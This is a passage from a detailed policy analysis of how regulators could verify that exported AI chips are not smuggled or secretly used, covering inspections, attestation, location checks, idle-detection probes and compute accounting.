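Visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald describe two ways of inspecting by video. In the first, company staff show the server rooms and serial numbers in a live session using fixed cameras. Each camera has a cryptographic certificate that identifies it and is in view of at least one other camera, which would record any tampering. In the second, an employee walks through the building with a camera while the auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular server or hold up a code the auditor has just supplied. These unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald rate both video methods as moderately effective and on-site inspection as highly effective.

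Video makes it easier to check a large sample but does little to improve q. A relabelled replica would probably look at least as convincing on a screen as in a warehouse, where an inspector can pick at the sticker or plug in the machine. Staff can also show the auditor a dashboard listing every chip as present, but the dashboard is the operator's own. Fixed cameras are more useful if they record continuously, because they can then show people carrying equipment out between inspections. In the Super Micro case, surveillance footage captured the alleged relabelling.

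The verifier could instead have owners send chips in for inspection. Under a random return request, BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry and give the owner a short deadline, such as 24 to 48 hours, to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the identifiers and look for swapped labels and replicas before returning the chips. The offices would need secure storage and staff training, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A big advantage of this method is that the verifier physically has the chip. If the office had the equipment to run it, q for a non-working replica would be close to one.

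An owner with a hidden site a short flight away could beat the deadline, which is meant to prevent fetching chips from abroad. The owner learns exactly which chips to produce, and if 500 of the example site's 10,000 are missing, a request for 60 will include only about three of them. Three loose accelerators fit in a suitcase, so the owner could have them back within a day and then hand all 60 to an ordinary courier. The method works better against chips that are far away or already sold.

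Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to be a light burden, because data centres already remove chips that fail. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which found that about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, the example site would replace 45 chips a year. A request for 60 chips would require more removals than a normal year of repairs. Requesting only five a year would be a light burden, but it would lower the chance of discovering that 500 were missing to about 23%.

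The burden is easier to justify if BIS spreads the requests over a whole country, because the sample size needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total. Suppose a country has 20 sites like the one in the example, with 200,000 chips in all. If 5% are missing across the country, a request for 60 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, and each site has to send only three on average. If 500 chips are missing from one site and none from the other 19, the chance falls to 14%. Return requests can therefore measure smuggling across a country with a small sample, but they are a weak check on any one operator unless BIS concentrates them on that operator.

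### Telling removals from repairs

Ordinary repairs also give a dishonest operator an excuse for missing chips. At 45 replacements a year, the example site would lose just under four chips a month to hardware faults. An operator who took 500 chips at once could not pass them off as repairs, because the site would normally take 11 years to replace that many. But a patient operator might report a few working chips as broken each month and keep them.

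This is a slow way to divert compute. By reporting 90 failures a year instead of 45, the operator would gain 45 chips, or less than half a percent of the site's capacity. Reporting 90 failures would also be conspicuous, because if chips fail independently at the expected rate, an honest site would report more than 61 in only about 1% of years.

That calculation assumes that the verifier knows the true failure rate. In the fleet of 1,056, a rate of 0.45% means about five replacements a year, which is a small number to base a rule for other data centres on. Chips that are from another generation or run hotter may fail more or less often. If the example site's true rate were 0.2%, the operator could claim 0.45% and take 25 working chips a year without looking unusual.

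The verifier can avoid most of this guesswork by requiring the operator to keep each failed chip until an inspector has seen it. To hide a removal, the operator would then have to present a broken chip with the removed chip's serial number, and relabelling a broken chip is harder than faking an entry in a repair log.

Repairs can also cause false alarms. In a list that is six months old, honest repairs will have made about 22 of the 10,000 entries out of date, and a sample of 60 has about a one-in-eight chance of including at least one of them. The half-yearly reports from Validated End Users are therefore a poor basis for sampling on their own. The inventory log is better if the operator updates it at every swap.

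### Notice and frequency

An inspection shows what is at a site on one day, and an operator who knows the date can prepare for it. In the Super Micro case, the replicas were allegedly displayed for particular audits. Operators can also remove accelerators after the inspectors leave, and Tom's Hardware reports that US authorities have uncovered schemes in which this happened.

With enough notice, the operator can bring the missing chips back. A GB300 rack can weigh more than 1,500 kg, but a few lorries could carry seven of them from a hidden site in the same region within days. The operator might also borrow similar chips from another company and change the labels. Even a complete count finds no diversion if the racks are full of working chips on the day. Unannounced visits prevent most of this. If visits must be announced, the inspectors can keep the sample secret until they arrive, so that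 the operator has to restore all 500 chips and not just the three or so that the inspectors will ask to see. They can guard against borrowing by inspecting neighbouring sites on the same day, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do.

The time between inspections determines how long the operator can use diverted chips before anyone looks. Suppose inspectors come once a year and check 60 chips, and the operator removes 500 the day after a visit. The inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing at the next visit, but by then the 500 chips could have supplied 4.38 million chip-hours elsewhere. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, that is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or nearly a third of the computation used to train GPT-4.

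The inspectors could instead make 12 unannounced visits a year and check five chips each time. Each visit would have only about a 23% chance of finding the removal, but the chance over the year would still be 95%, and on average they would find it after four to five months. The operator would also lose the safe period that follows an annual visit. However, 12 trips cost far more than one, even though the inspectors check the same number of chips.

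Seals could reduce the need for frequent visits. After verifying a rack, an inspector could seal it and later check the seal instead of every chip inside. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that AI governance hardware in general should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA safeguards do, because preventing all tampering is unrealistic. Staff would still have to break seals for repairs, but with four failures a month, an inspector could review each case.

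### Megaspeed and the limits of a count

None of these measures helps against time diversion, since every chip stays in its rack. The count would be correct, the seals would be unbroken, and any chip BIS recalled would arrive on time and in working order.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, faces doubts about where its chips are and who uses them. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, cites press reports that describe Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with US$4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed that the company had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

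Nvidia staff who inspected the company's data centres saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, according to a news report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. An Nvidia official said Nvidia had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the stored chips made up the difference. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia stated that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. It gave no figure, so the statement does not rule out a partial diversion. If "substantially" meant 95% of 10,000 chips, for instance, 500 would be unaccounted for.

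A complete count would have shown only where the chips were. An inspector in Malaysia cannot tell from a chip's serial number whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. According to a later Tom's Hardware article, the New York Times investigation that drew attention to Megaspeed in October 2025 also concerned Chinese entities' remote access to restricted chips. The newspaper's report, reposted by World Trade Scanner as *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, says some Chinese companies have built large data centres in Southeast Asia in a legal grey area.

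Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The US government put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026, citing a significant risk that Megaspeed was involved in diversion, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a GB300 rack, which is illegal to ship to China without a US licence, was in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed's founder. Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted the rack.

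The rack became known because a Chinese company had pledged it as loan collateral and put its serial number in the paperwork. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Bloomberg entered the number into a public warranty database and traced the rack to its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, which declined to say who had bought it. With the central registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose, BIS could have looked up the registered owner and asked to see the rack at its declared address.

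## Testing whether a chip is genuine, in place and idle

Anyone can copy a serial number, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case allegedly showed. A working chip is better evidence because it holds a secret key that the operator cannot easily read and has a top speed that the operator cannot raise much. A verifier can use the key to test whether the chip is genuine and roughly where it is, and use its top speed to test whether it has spare capacity. These tests run over a network, so testing all 10,000 chips at the example site need not cost much more than testing 60.

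### How a chip proves its identity

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support attestation, in which a chip sends a signed reply that proves its identity and reports the state of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Nvidia introduced the feature with the H100 generation, for customers who process private data on machines they do not control. Nvidia publishes few details of the procedure, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs much of it from intercepted messages between an H100 and its driver.

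During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different secret key into the fuses of every chip, where only a security processor inside the chip can read it. Attestation then works like this:

1. When the chip starts up, it combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key.
2. The verifier collects five certificates that link the attestation key to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of the top certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the others.
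3. The chip signs a report with the attestation key. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash (a short code that changes if the underlying data changes) of a piece of firmware or a setting.
4. The verifier checks the signature, downloads the hashes that Nvidia expects for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

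A non-working replica can't complete the procedure because it has no key. A genuine but weaker chip has a different key from the chip it replaced, so a verifier with a list of the declared chips' certificates will notice the swap. The verifier should also put a fresh random number in each request, or the operator could replay an old report.

According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's security model does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its wiring, which is difficult and likely to ruin the chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring, citing research that broke Nvidia's confidential computing mode at low cost. A cloud company might not attempt such an attack, but a state that wanted to cheat on a treaty could have its own laboratory to carry one out.

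Even an unbroken attestation does not show how a chip is used. The hashes describe the firmware, and they are the same whether the chip sat idle or trained an undeclared model. The H100 has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but Monfared and colleagues point out that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them. Ansari rates adapted counters as the weakest of three designs for metering computation on the chip, because engineers built them for debugging. No working prototype of a purpose-built meter exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

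Attestation also does not establish where the chip is. An operator who has moved 500 chips to a hidden site can keep them online and forward the verifier's requests to them, and all 500 will return valid signatures.

### Timing the reply

A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a fast reply shows that a chip is nearby. In a delay-based location check, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and returns it, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

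maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond.

If the signal travels through fibre, a reply within 1 ms puts the chip within 100 km of the landmark. Microwave links are faster, so a cautious verifier would assume the full speed of light and use a radius of 150 km instead.

A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one. The chip may be far away, the traffic may have taken a detour, or the operator may have added a delay on purpose. The verifier therefore has to require proof that a chip is near its declared address, and follow up if the proof doesn't arrive. Checking only that no evidence places the chip in China would be useless.

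The circles are larger in practice, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to locate several rented machines. For one in Sofia, they timed signals to 30 reference points and got a smallest circle of 3,168 km, which left Reykjavik as a possible location. They did better by sending signals towards a machine from many public measurement stations. With 168 stations, the nearest of which had a round-trip time of 0.79 ms, they placed a server with an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations they tried. They discarded a 169th station because its reported reply was impossibly fast for its registered position, which was probably wrong. For a server with an older V100, in an area with fewer stations, they could narrow the location only to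 within 270 km.

Avellar and Grunewald list several ways to evade such checks. An operator with a private high-speed fibre line can make a distant chip seem closer than it is if the verifier has calibrated its distances on slower public routes. Someone who takes over a landmark can falsify the times. The method also works only while a chip is powered on and connected, so it can't track chips during shipping or storage. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry of chips' declared locations and a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries.

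The cited estimates put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small next to chipmakers' profits. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It favours a central system of timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads, but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not a declared data centre from a warehouse across town.

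### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, uses an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers, reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The system works with three generations of chips, Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and adds attestation for the two newer ones. Nvidia uses server data and communication delays to judge whether a chip is at an authorised location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

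On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software, which had been optional (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia says the system already covers more than 100,000 chips, but it has given no start date for the requirement, and TecnoAndroid notes that the number of chips covered is little indication of how well the system detects diversion. The arrangement also leaves the seller of the chips in charge of checking its own customers. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers instead.

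Congress may soon require some form of checking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would mandate location checks and make manufacturers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

That March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers may have disagreed. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026),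 which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence came about two weeks later.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but its prospects had improved. Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to include it in the defence package, and that Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century.

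The bill would not necessarily lead to timed replies. Rehman, a self-described non-expert, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March text lists periodic on-site audits and location pings as alternatives and lets the Commerce Department choose. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. The bill concerns chips that leave for prohibited destinations, so an operator who diverts 5% of a chip's hours without moving it would comply.

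### Recognising a chip by its memory delays

Many rented chips, especially consumer models, offer customers no attestation. Alpay and Alpay propose a substitute that needs no secret key. A chip such as the B200 contains dozens of small processors, and the time each one takes to fetch data depends on where in memory the data sits. A short program can time these fetches to map the chip's internal delays. The researchers store this map in a small file they call a topology certificate.

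The researchers measured five rented chips. They found one undivided memory system in the V100. The H200's 132 processors split into two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's side took 31 clock cycles longer. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon joined together. Its 148 processors split into two groups of 74, and reading from the other side took 30 cycles longer, or about 15 nanoseconds. Random variation was much smaller, typically 0.09 cycles on another chip that the researchers kept at full load for six hours.

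An operator who replaced B200s with V100s would therefore fail the test even if the labels and software showed the right model. It is less certain that the map can distinguish two chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay told two chips apart with 100% accuracy, but those chips were different products with different numbers of processors. For chips of the same model, they rely on earlier research by others.

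Their claim that the map also strengthens location checks is doubtful. They argue that a nearby stand-in computer could not reproduce the distant chip's delays. But in the B200 test, the stations timed replies from a network port on the server, while a full map takes about 2.5 seconds to make. In that time, a request could travel to another continent and back many times. A key that signs the timed reply itself is much better protection.

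The method suits customers who run the timing program themselves to check what they have rented. In an inspection, the operator would run it and send in the results. A verifier can confirm that the numbers match their hashes, but the operator can still resubmit an old map of the declared chip. Alpay and Alpay accept that a host can refuse to run the test, and that vendor attestation is stronger where it exists.

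### Four probes for a hidden load

A chip that is secretly busy has less speed and memory to spare. Monfared and colleagues use this to test claims that a chip is idle. The verifier sends the chip a task, checks the answer and measures how long it took. The researchers built four kinds of task, each loading a different part of the chip.

The simplest test is proof of work, the kind of puzzle that secures Bitcoin. The chip has to find an input whose hash falls below a target, and the only known method is trial and error. The verifier can check the answer with a single calculation. The researchers tried this on a T4, an older and smaller Nvidia chip. The puzzle took longer alongside a language model that used about 2 GB of memory than it did alone, and longer still alongside one that used about 9 GB.

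The time a chip takes to solve any one puzzle depends heavily on luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the verifier has to average many puzzles. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the verifier would need about 33 puzzles to have a 95% chance of noticing that a chip takes twice as long as it should. Noticing a 10% slowdown would take about 1,700 puzzles.

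A verifiable delay function has more predictable timing. The chip squares a very large number repeatedly, and each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors cannot speed up a single chain. The researchers ran up to 256 chains in parallel on the T4, and the timings varied much less than with proof of work. But these calculations use the chip's general-purpose cores, while language models do most of their arithmetic in separate matrix units called tensor cores. A hidden model that relied mainly on tensor cores would disturb this probe less.

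For that reason the third probe consists of matrix multiplications. On an H100, the researchers used square matrices with 32,768 rows, and larger language models again caused longer delays. The verifier can check the product without an H100 by multiplying both sides by a random vector and seeing whether the results agree. One such check catches a wrong product at least half the time, so the five checks the researchers used would miss it at most once in 32 attempts. All five take about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication.

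The fourth probe tests memory. The verifier fills most of the chip's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. At unpredictable moments, it sends a fresh random number and asks for a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for a hidden model, the chip must fetch it over a slower connection, which delays the response. With 60 GB of data on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds over 550 measurements, and response times with and without the fetch were easy to tell apart. A 72-billion-parameter model pushed part of the data out and caused a visible delay.

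A hidden job could still fit in the 20 GB that the test data leaves free on an 80 GB H100. The weights of a 72-billion-parameter model take up about 144 GB at the usual 16-bit precision, so an operator could spread them over ten chips at 14.4 GB each without displacing the test data. The researchers tested single chips. To rule out a job spread across many chips at a large site, a verifier would need to reserve more memory.

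The probes also place different loads on the chip. In ten-minute trials, the three computing puzzles ran continuously, drew extra power and noticeably slowed the language models that shared the chip. The memory test ran at random intervals of up to two minutes and had almost no effect on power or speed. But it occupies three-quarters of an H100's memory, so it is practical mainly for chips that the operator says are idle.

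### Can the operator fake the result?

The puzzles run on the operator's own machines, and an operator who controls the software, and perhaps the chip's firmware, can make any dashboard show an idle chip. Monfared and colleagues therefore assume that both the host computer and the chip are untrustworthy. In their approach, the verifier chooses the task, times it and checks the result, without relying on any reading from the site. New firmware can't give a chip more memory bandwidth than its circuits allow, so an operator needs real capacity to make a busy chip seem idle, though it can easily make an idle chip seem busy.

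Requiring a chip to solve a puzzle guards against false readings, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the chip was idle. An operator could pause the hidden job when a puzzle arrives, solve it at full speed and then resume. Continuous puzzles leave no time for this, and the memory test slows it down because the operator has to move the job's data back before resuming. An operator could also pass the puzzle to another chip. To discourage this, the researchers add a calculation whose rounding errors depend on the chip model, though they admit that this doesn't securely tie the answer to a particular chip and that an identical chip would pass. They accept this risk in their threat model, but a verifier checking 10,000 identical chips can't. It would have to test all the chips at once, so that none was free to help another.

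Monfared and colleagues claim only that the measurements indicate use, not that they prove it. They have not set alarm thresholds or measured how often the probes would miss a hidden job or wrongly flag an honest operator. Their experiments also ran ordinary language models in the background, with no one trying to evade detection. The probes' detection probability is therefore not yet known, even for a single chip.

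### Applying the tests to 10,000 chips

If the operator of the example site removed 500 chips and switched them off or disconnected them, they would not respond to attestation requests. Hardware faults could explain a few missing replies, but with 45 replacements a year and a week for each repair, only about one chip would be away on an average day. If the chips were still online at a hidden site 500 km away, their replies would take at least 5 ms over fibre, while replies from the declared site could reach a local landmark in well under 1 ms. At 10 km the extra delay would be about 0.1 ms, which a location check would probably miss. Location checks are therefore better at detecting chips exported to another country than chips moved nearby.

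Suppose the operator has replaced 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips with half-speed units. Attestation would expose them, unless the operator forwarded the requests to the original chips. As a separate check, the verifier could test speed by sending one proof-of-work or matrix puzzle to each chip at the same moment and averaging the solving times. Chance would shift this average by only about 1%. Even if the site shared the work perfectly among its chips, its lost capacity would raise the average by 5.3%, and the verifier would notice over 99% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate. This assumes that the verifier knows how fast an honest site would be. If it overestimates the honest average by 3%, that error would hide much of the slowdown. The operator could also forward some puzzles to the original chips at their new location, but this would interrupt the hidden work there.

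With time diversion, all 10,000 chips pass attestation and the location check, and the operator can pause the hidden work during a speed test. The memory probe is useful if the operator claims that the chips were idle during the diverted hours. A probe run at random intervals averaging one minute would check each chip about 2,190 times during a 36.5-hour block of hidden work, so detection would depend only on whether the probe can recognise the job.

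But the operator can record the 36.5 hours as work for a customer instead of idle time, and the verifier would then expect a slow answer. None of the four probes shows whether a busy chip is doing that customer's work or training an undeclared model, and recognising the kind of work from the chip's other signals is a harder problem. The verifier can, however, check whether the operator's recorded hours add up.

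## Balancing usage records against capacity

A working chip can run for 24 hours a day, so an operator who spends some of those hours on undeclared work must either leave a gap in its records or fill the gap with something false. In compute accounting, the verifier works out the size of the gap:

unaccounted compute = capacity − verified declared use − documented downtime

Suppose the chips at the 10,000-chip site normally spend 90% of a 730-hour month on declared jobs, and the rest under repair or waiting for work. An operator who diverts 5% of capacity can present the month in three ways:

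| Chip-hours in the month | Honest site | Gap left open | Jobs padded | Downtime padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 7,300,000 | 7,300,000 | 7,300,000 | 7,300,000 |
| Declared use | 6,570,000 | 6,205,000 | 6,570,000 | 6,205,000 |
| Documented downtime | 730,000 | 730,000 | 730,000 | 1,095,000 |
| Unaccounted | 0 | 365,000 | 0 | 0 |

An operator who leaves a gap between the records and capacity hopes that it will pass as error, as in the "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) that nuclear inspectors look for. The operator could instead close the gap by overstating every job's chip-hours by 5.9% or overstating downtime by 50%. Either would make recorded use and downtime add up to capacity, so the verifier has to check the individual entries as well as the total. Re-running samples of recorded work can show whether the jobs were real, but the verifier must also judge whether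 they needed as many chip-hours as the operator claims.

Removal and substitution also upset the balance. Removal leaves the site with less capacity than it declared. After substitution, the chip-hours still add up but the same jobs take longer, and the verifier will notice this only by comparing the hours with the amount of work done.

The balance does not have to be exact. Scher and Thiergart say the goal is to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. If the rule bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the operator in the example would need 19 months to break it with 5% of the site's capacity, so the verifier might tolerate a gap of that size.

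### Provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose a simpler kind of compute accounting for cloud companies, called a provisioning audit. The United States might let foreign cloud companies buy its chips on condition that they supply no more than a set amount of computing to certain customers. Each company would have to calculate how much each customer received by multiplying peak FLOP per second, utilisation, active seconds and the number of accelerators.

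The company collects its allocation logs, which show what chips each customer had and for how long, along with billing records and any readings of utilisation or power. It applies the formula to every job, adds up the jobs for each customer and compares the result with the total hours it billed. Twice a year it reports the figures to BIS or an accredited auditor.

For a customer who rents 1,000 of the example's chips for 30 days at 40% utilisation, the formula gives

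10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The number of chips and the time are easy to establish, since customers pay by the chip-hour, but utilisation is harder. If the company cannot measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it use a default value or infer one from power readings. But according to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. If the default is 40% and the customer achieves 50%, the customer received 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the report understates it by a fifth.

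The cloud company carries out every step of this audit, which is reasonable if the suspect is a customer but not if the company is diverting its own chips. Invoices offer some protection, because a company that overstated a customer's hours would need the customer's records to match, but there are no invoices for the work a company does for itself. Baker and colleagues suggest adding financial audits to check whether an organisation's cash flows add up, and note that forging the documents is harder if employees can report it to the verifier.

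Avellar and Grunewald rate provisioning audits as moderately effective, which on their scale means that a sophisticated actor could evade them.

### How many hours should a job take?

Baker and colleagues consider the harder case of a verifier who does not trust the operator's figures. One option is to count the hours in which the chips were active, for example with electricity meters, and then calculate how many of those hours the declared work explains:

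chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

In a normal month, the example site's declared jobs total about 9.46 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip has a peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, so at 40% utilisation the jobs account for 6.57 million chip-hours. If the operator has secretly improved its software and reaches 42.4% utilisation, it can finish the same jobs in 6.205 million chip-hours and use the other 365,000 for something else. An error of 2.4 percentage points in the verifier's estimate of utilisation would therefore hide the whole diversion.

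To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume that the operator is highly efficient. But if the verifier assumes 45% efficiency and an honest site achieves only 40%, the declared jobs will account for 5.84 million chip-hours, and the operator will seem to be hiding 10% of its capacity. The verifier could reduce this risk by basing its assumption on what similar clusters have achieved, or on a detailed model of the hardware. The verifier could also help the operator reach the assumed efficiency, which would save the operator money but mean handing technology to a possible rival.

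Another option is to estimate how many operations the chips performed, for instance from their electricity use, and compare that with the number the declared work required. The two figures can differ even if no compute was diverted, because chips often repeat calculations during training. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text). Two are for the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to improve it. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so operators often discard some and recalculate them.

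Researchers distinguish model FLOP, which count each necessary operation once, from hardware FLOP, which also include repeated operations. If the chips repeat the entire forward pass, they perform eight operations for every six necessary ones. An operator who claimed to do this but stored the results of the first pass instead could use a quarter of the measured operations for hidden work.

The verifier could refuse to allow for repeats, but Baker and colleagues warn that avoiding them would make training substantially less efficient. The problem does not normally arise in inference (running a finished model), because the two counts are the same.

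An operator can also hide work by exploiting differences between machines. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B in a given time, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims that each server did the job it is worse at, which accounts for 100 units of each job. In fact each did the job it is better at, leaving another 100 units of A and 100 of B undeclared. To prevent this, the verifier can require operators to assign jobs to machines efficiently, which they would normally want to do.

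Finally, the verifier could accept only chip-hours whose power draw and data traffic matched the pattern expected of a verified job. This check could also reveal a secret software improvement if the improvement changed the pattern. It would fail if the operator could finish a job in fewer hours without changing the pattern.

### Receipts from the chips

The verifier would have less to estimate if each chip kept a trustworthy record of its own work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing every AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, that monitors what goes in and out. The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts showing which data the chip processed and how many operations it used.

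When one chip passes an intermediate result to another, its guarantee processor would attach a receipt for the work so far, and the next chip's processor would add its own share. If three chips contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a model, a combined receipt could state that the model took X + Y + Z FLOP. To protect the operator's secrets, it could instead state only that the total was below some limit.

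Receipts for all of a site's jobs can also show that it did not carry out a banned training run. If the recorded jobs used the site's full capacity and none of them contributed to such a run, there was no capacity left for one. The guarantee processors could also confirm that chips were idle or switched off, which is otherwise hard to prove.

A dishonest operator might delete the receipts for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could keep a secure count of the receipts it has issued, so that a missing one would leave a gap in the sequence. Each receipt could also state how many chip-hours the work took, and the operator would then have to produce every receipt to account for the site's capacity. This works only if the verifier can detect overclocking, in which a chip runs faster than normal and does extra work in each recorded hour.

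Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that the system has to avoid counting the same operations twice, and that an operator could do part of the work elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as training data. They think these problems are probably solvable, but expect early versions to compromise on security and to need occasional physical inspections. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until that happens, compute accounting will depend on estimates and on records that the operator could alter.

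### Why honest sites have gaps

Honest operators also lose chip-hours, and hardware failures waste more of them than you would expect from the number of broken chips. Replacing 45 chips a year takes up almost none of the example site's capacity. But in a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, and one failure can stop them all. Suppose a run on 8,000 chips stops 45 times a month, for hardware or software reasons, and loses an hour each time (both invented figures). The run then loses 360,000 chip-hours a month, or about 4.9% of the site's capacity.

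When a training run fails, some of the lost time is downtime while staff find the fault and restart the run. The chips spend the rest repeating work done since the operator last saved a copy of the model. A meter would record this repeated work as active time, although it adds nothing to the finished model. The verifier therefore needs a log of every stop, but an operator could invent some. Stops that the operator blames on broken chips should match the repair records, but a software crash leaves no broken part to inspect.

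Idle time is an easier excuse for a gap in the usage records, since a cloud company may have unsold capacity and chips may wait between jobs. A probe like the memory test of Monfared and colleagues could check whether a chip is idle now, but not whether it was idle three weeks ago. If the verifier can only read the logs afterwards, it needs an independent record of the hours claimed as idle, such as meter readings.

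Utilisation also varies for reasons unrelated to diversion. Baker and colleagues put it at around 50% in well-run training. They also cite Meta's observation that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Such daily changes largely cancel out over a month, but differences between kinds of job may not.

Even the peak rate could be wrong. A chipmaker colluding with the operator, perhaps because both were in the same country, could understate what its chips can do. Chips that were 5% faster than advertised would give the operator hidden capacity every month, while the usage records could still account for all of the declared capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the operator's chips with chips of known performance, or taking a sample apart and scanning the circuits.

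Verifiers may also underestimate their own errors. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to find the error of a nuclear measurement: adding up the known sources of error, and comparing repeated measurements of the same or similar items. The error found by comparison is often larger, partly because conditions at a plant vary and its items differ from those the inspectors used for calibration. A compute verifier could also underestimate its error if it based its utilisation estimates on test jobs unlike the operator's real ones.

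### The smallest diversion a balance can find

All these uncertainties combine into one error in the estimate of unaccounted compute. Assume that this error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, and that the verifier has already subtracted the average honest gap. If the verifier accepts false alarms in 5% of honest months, it sets the alarm at 1.645σ. To trigger the alarm 95% of the time, a diversion has to be another 1.645σ above that, so

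smallest diversion found with 95% probability = 3.29σ.

The verifier therefore needs σ to be about 1.5% of capacity to detect a 5% diversion. This is hard to achieve when utilisation alone can be off by several percentage points.

If σ is 3%, the alarm goes off at a gap of 4.9%. A diversion of 5% is only just above that, so the verifier has about a 51% chance of detecting it in any one month. The smallest diversion the verifier can detect 95% of the time is 9.9%, or 987 chips at the example site and 9,870 at a site with 100,000 chips.

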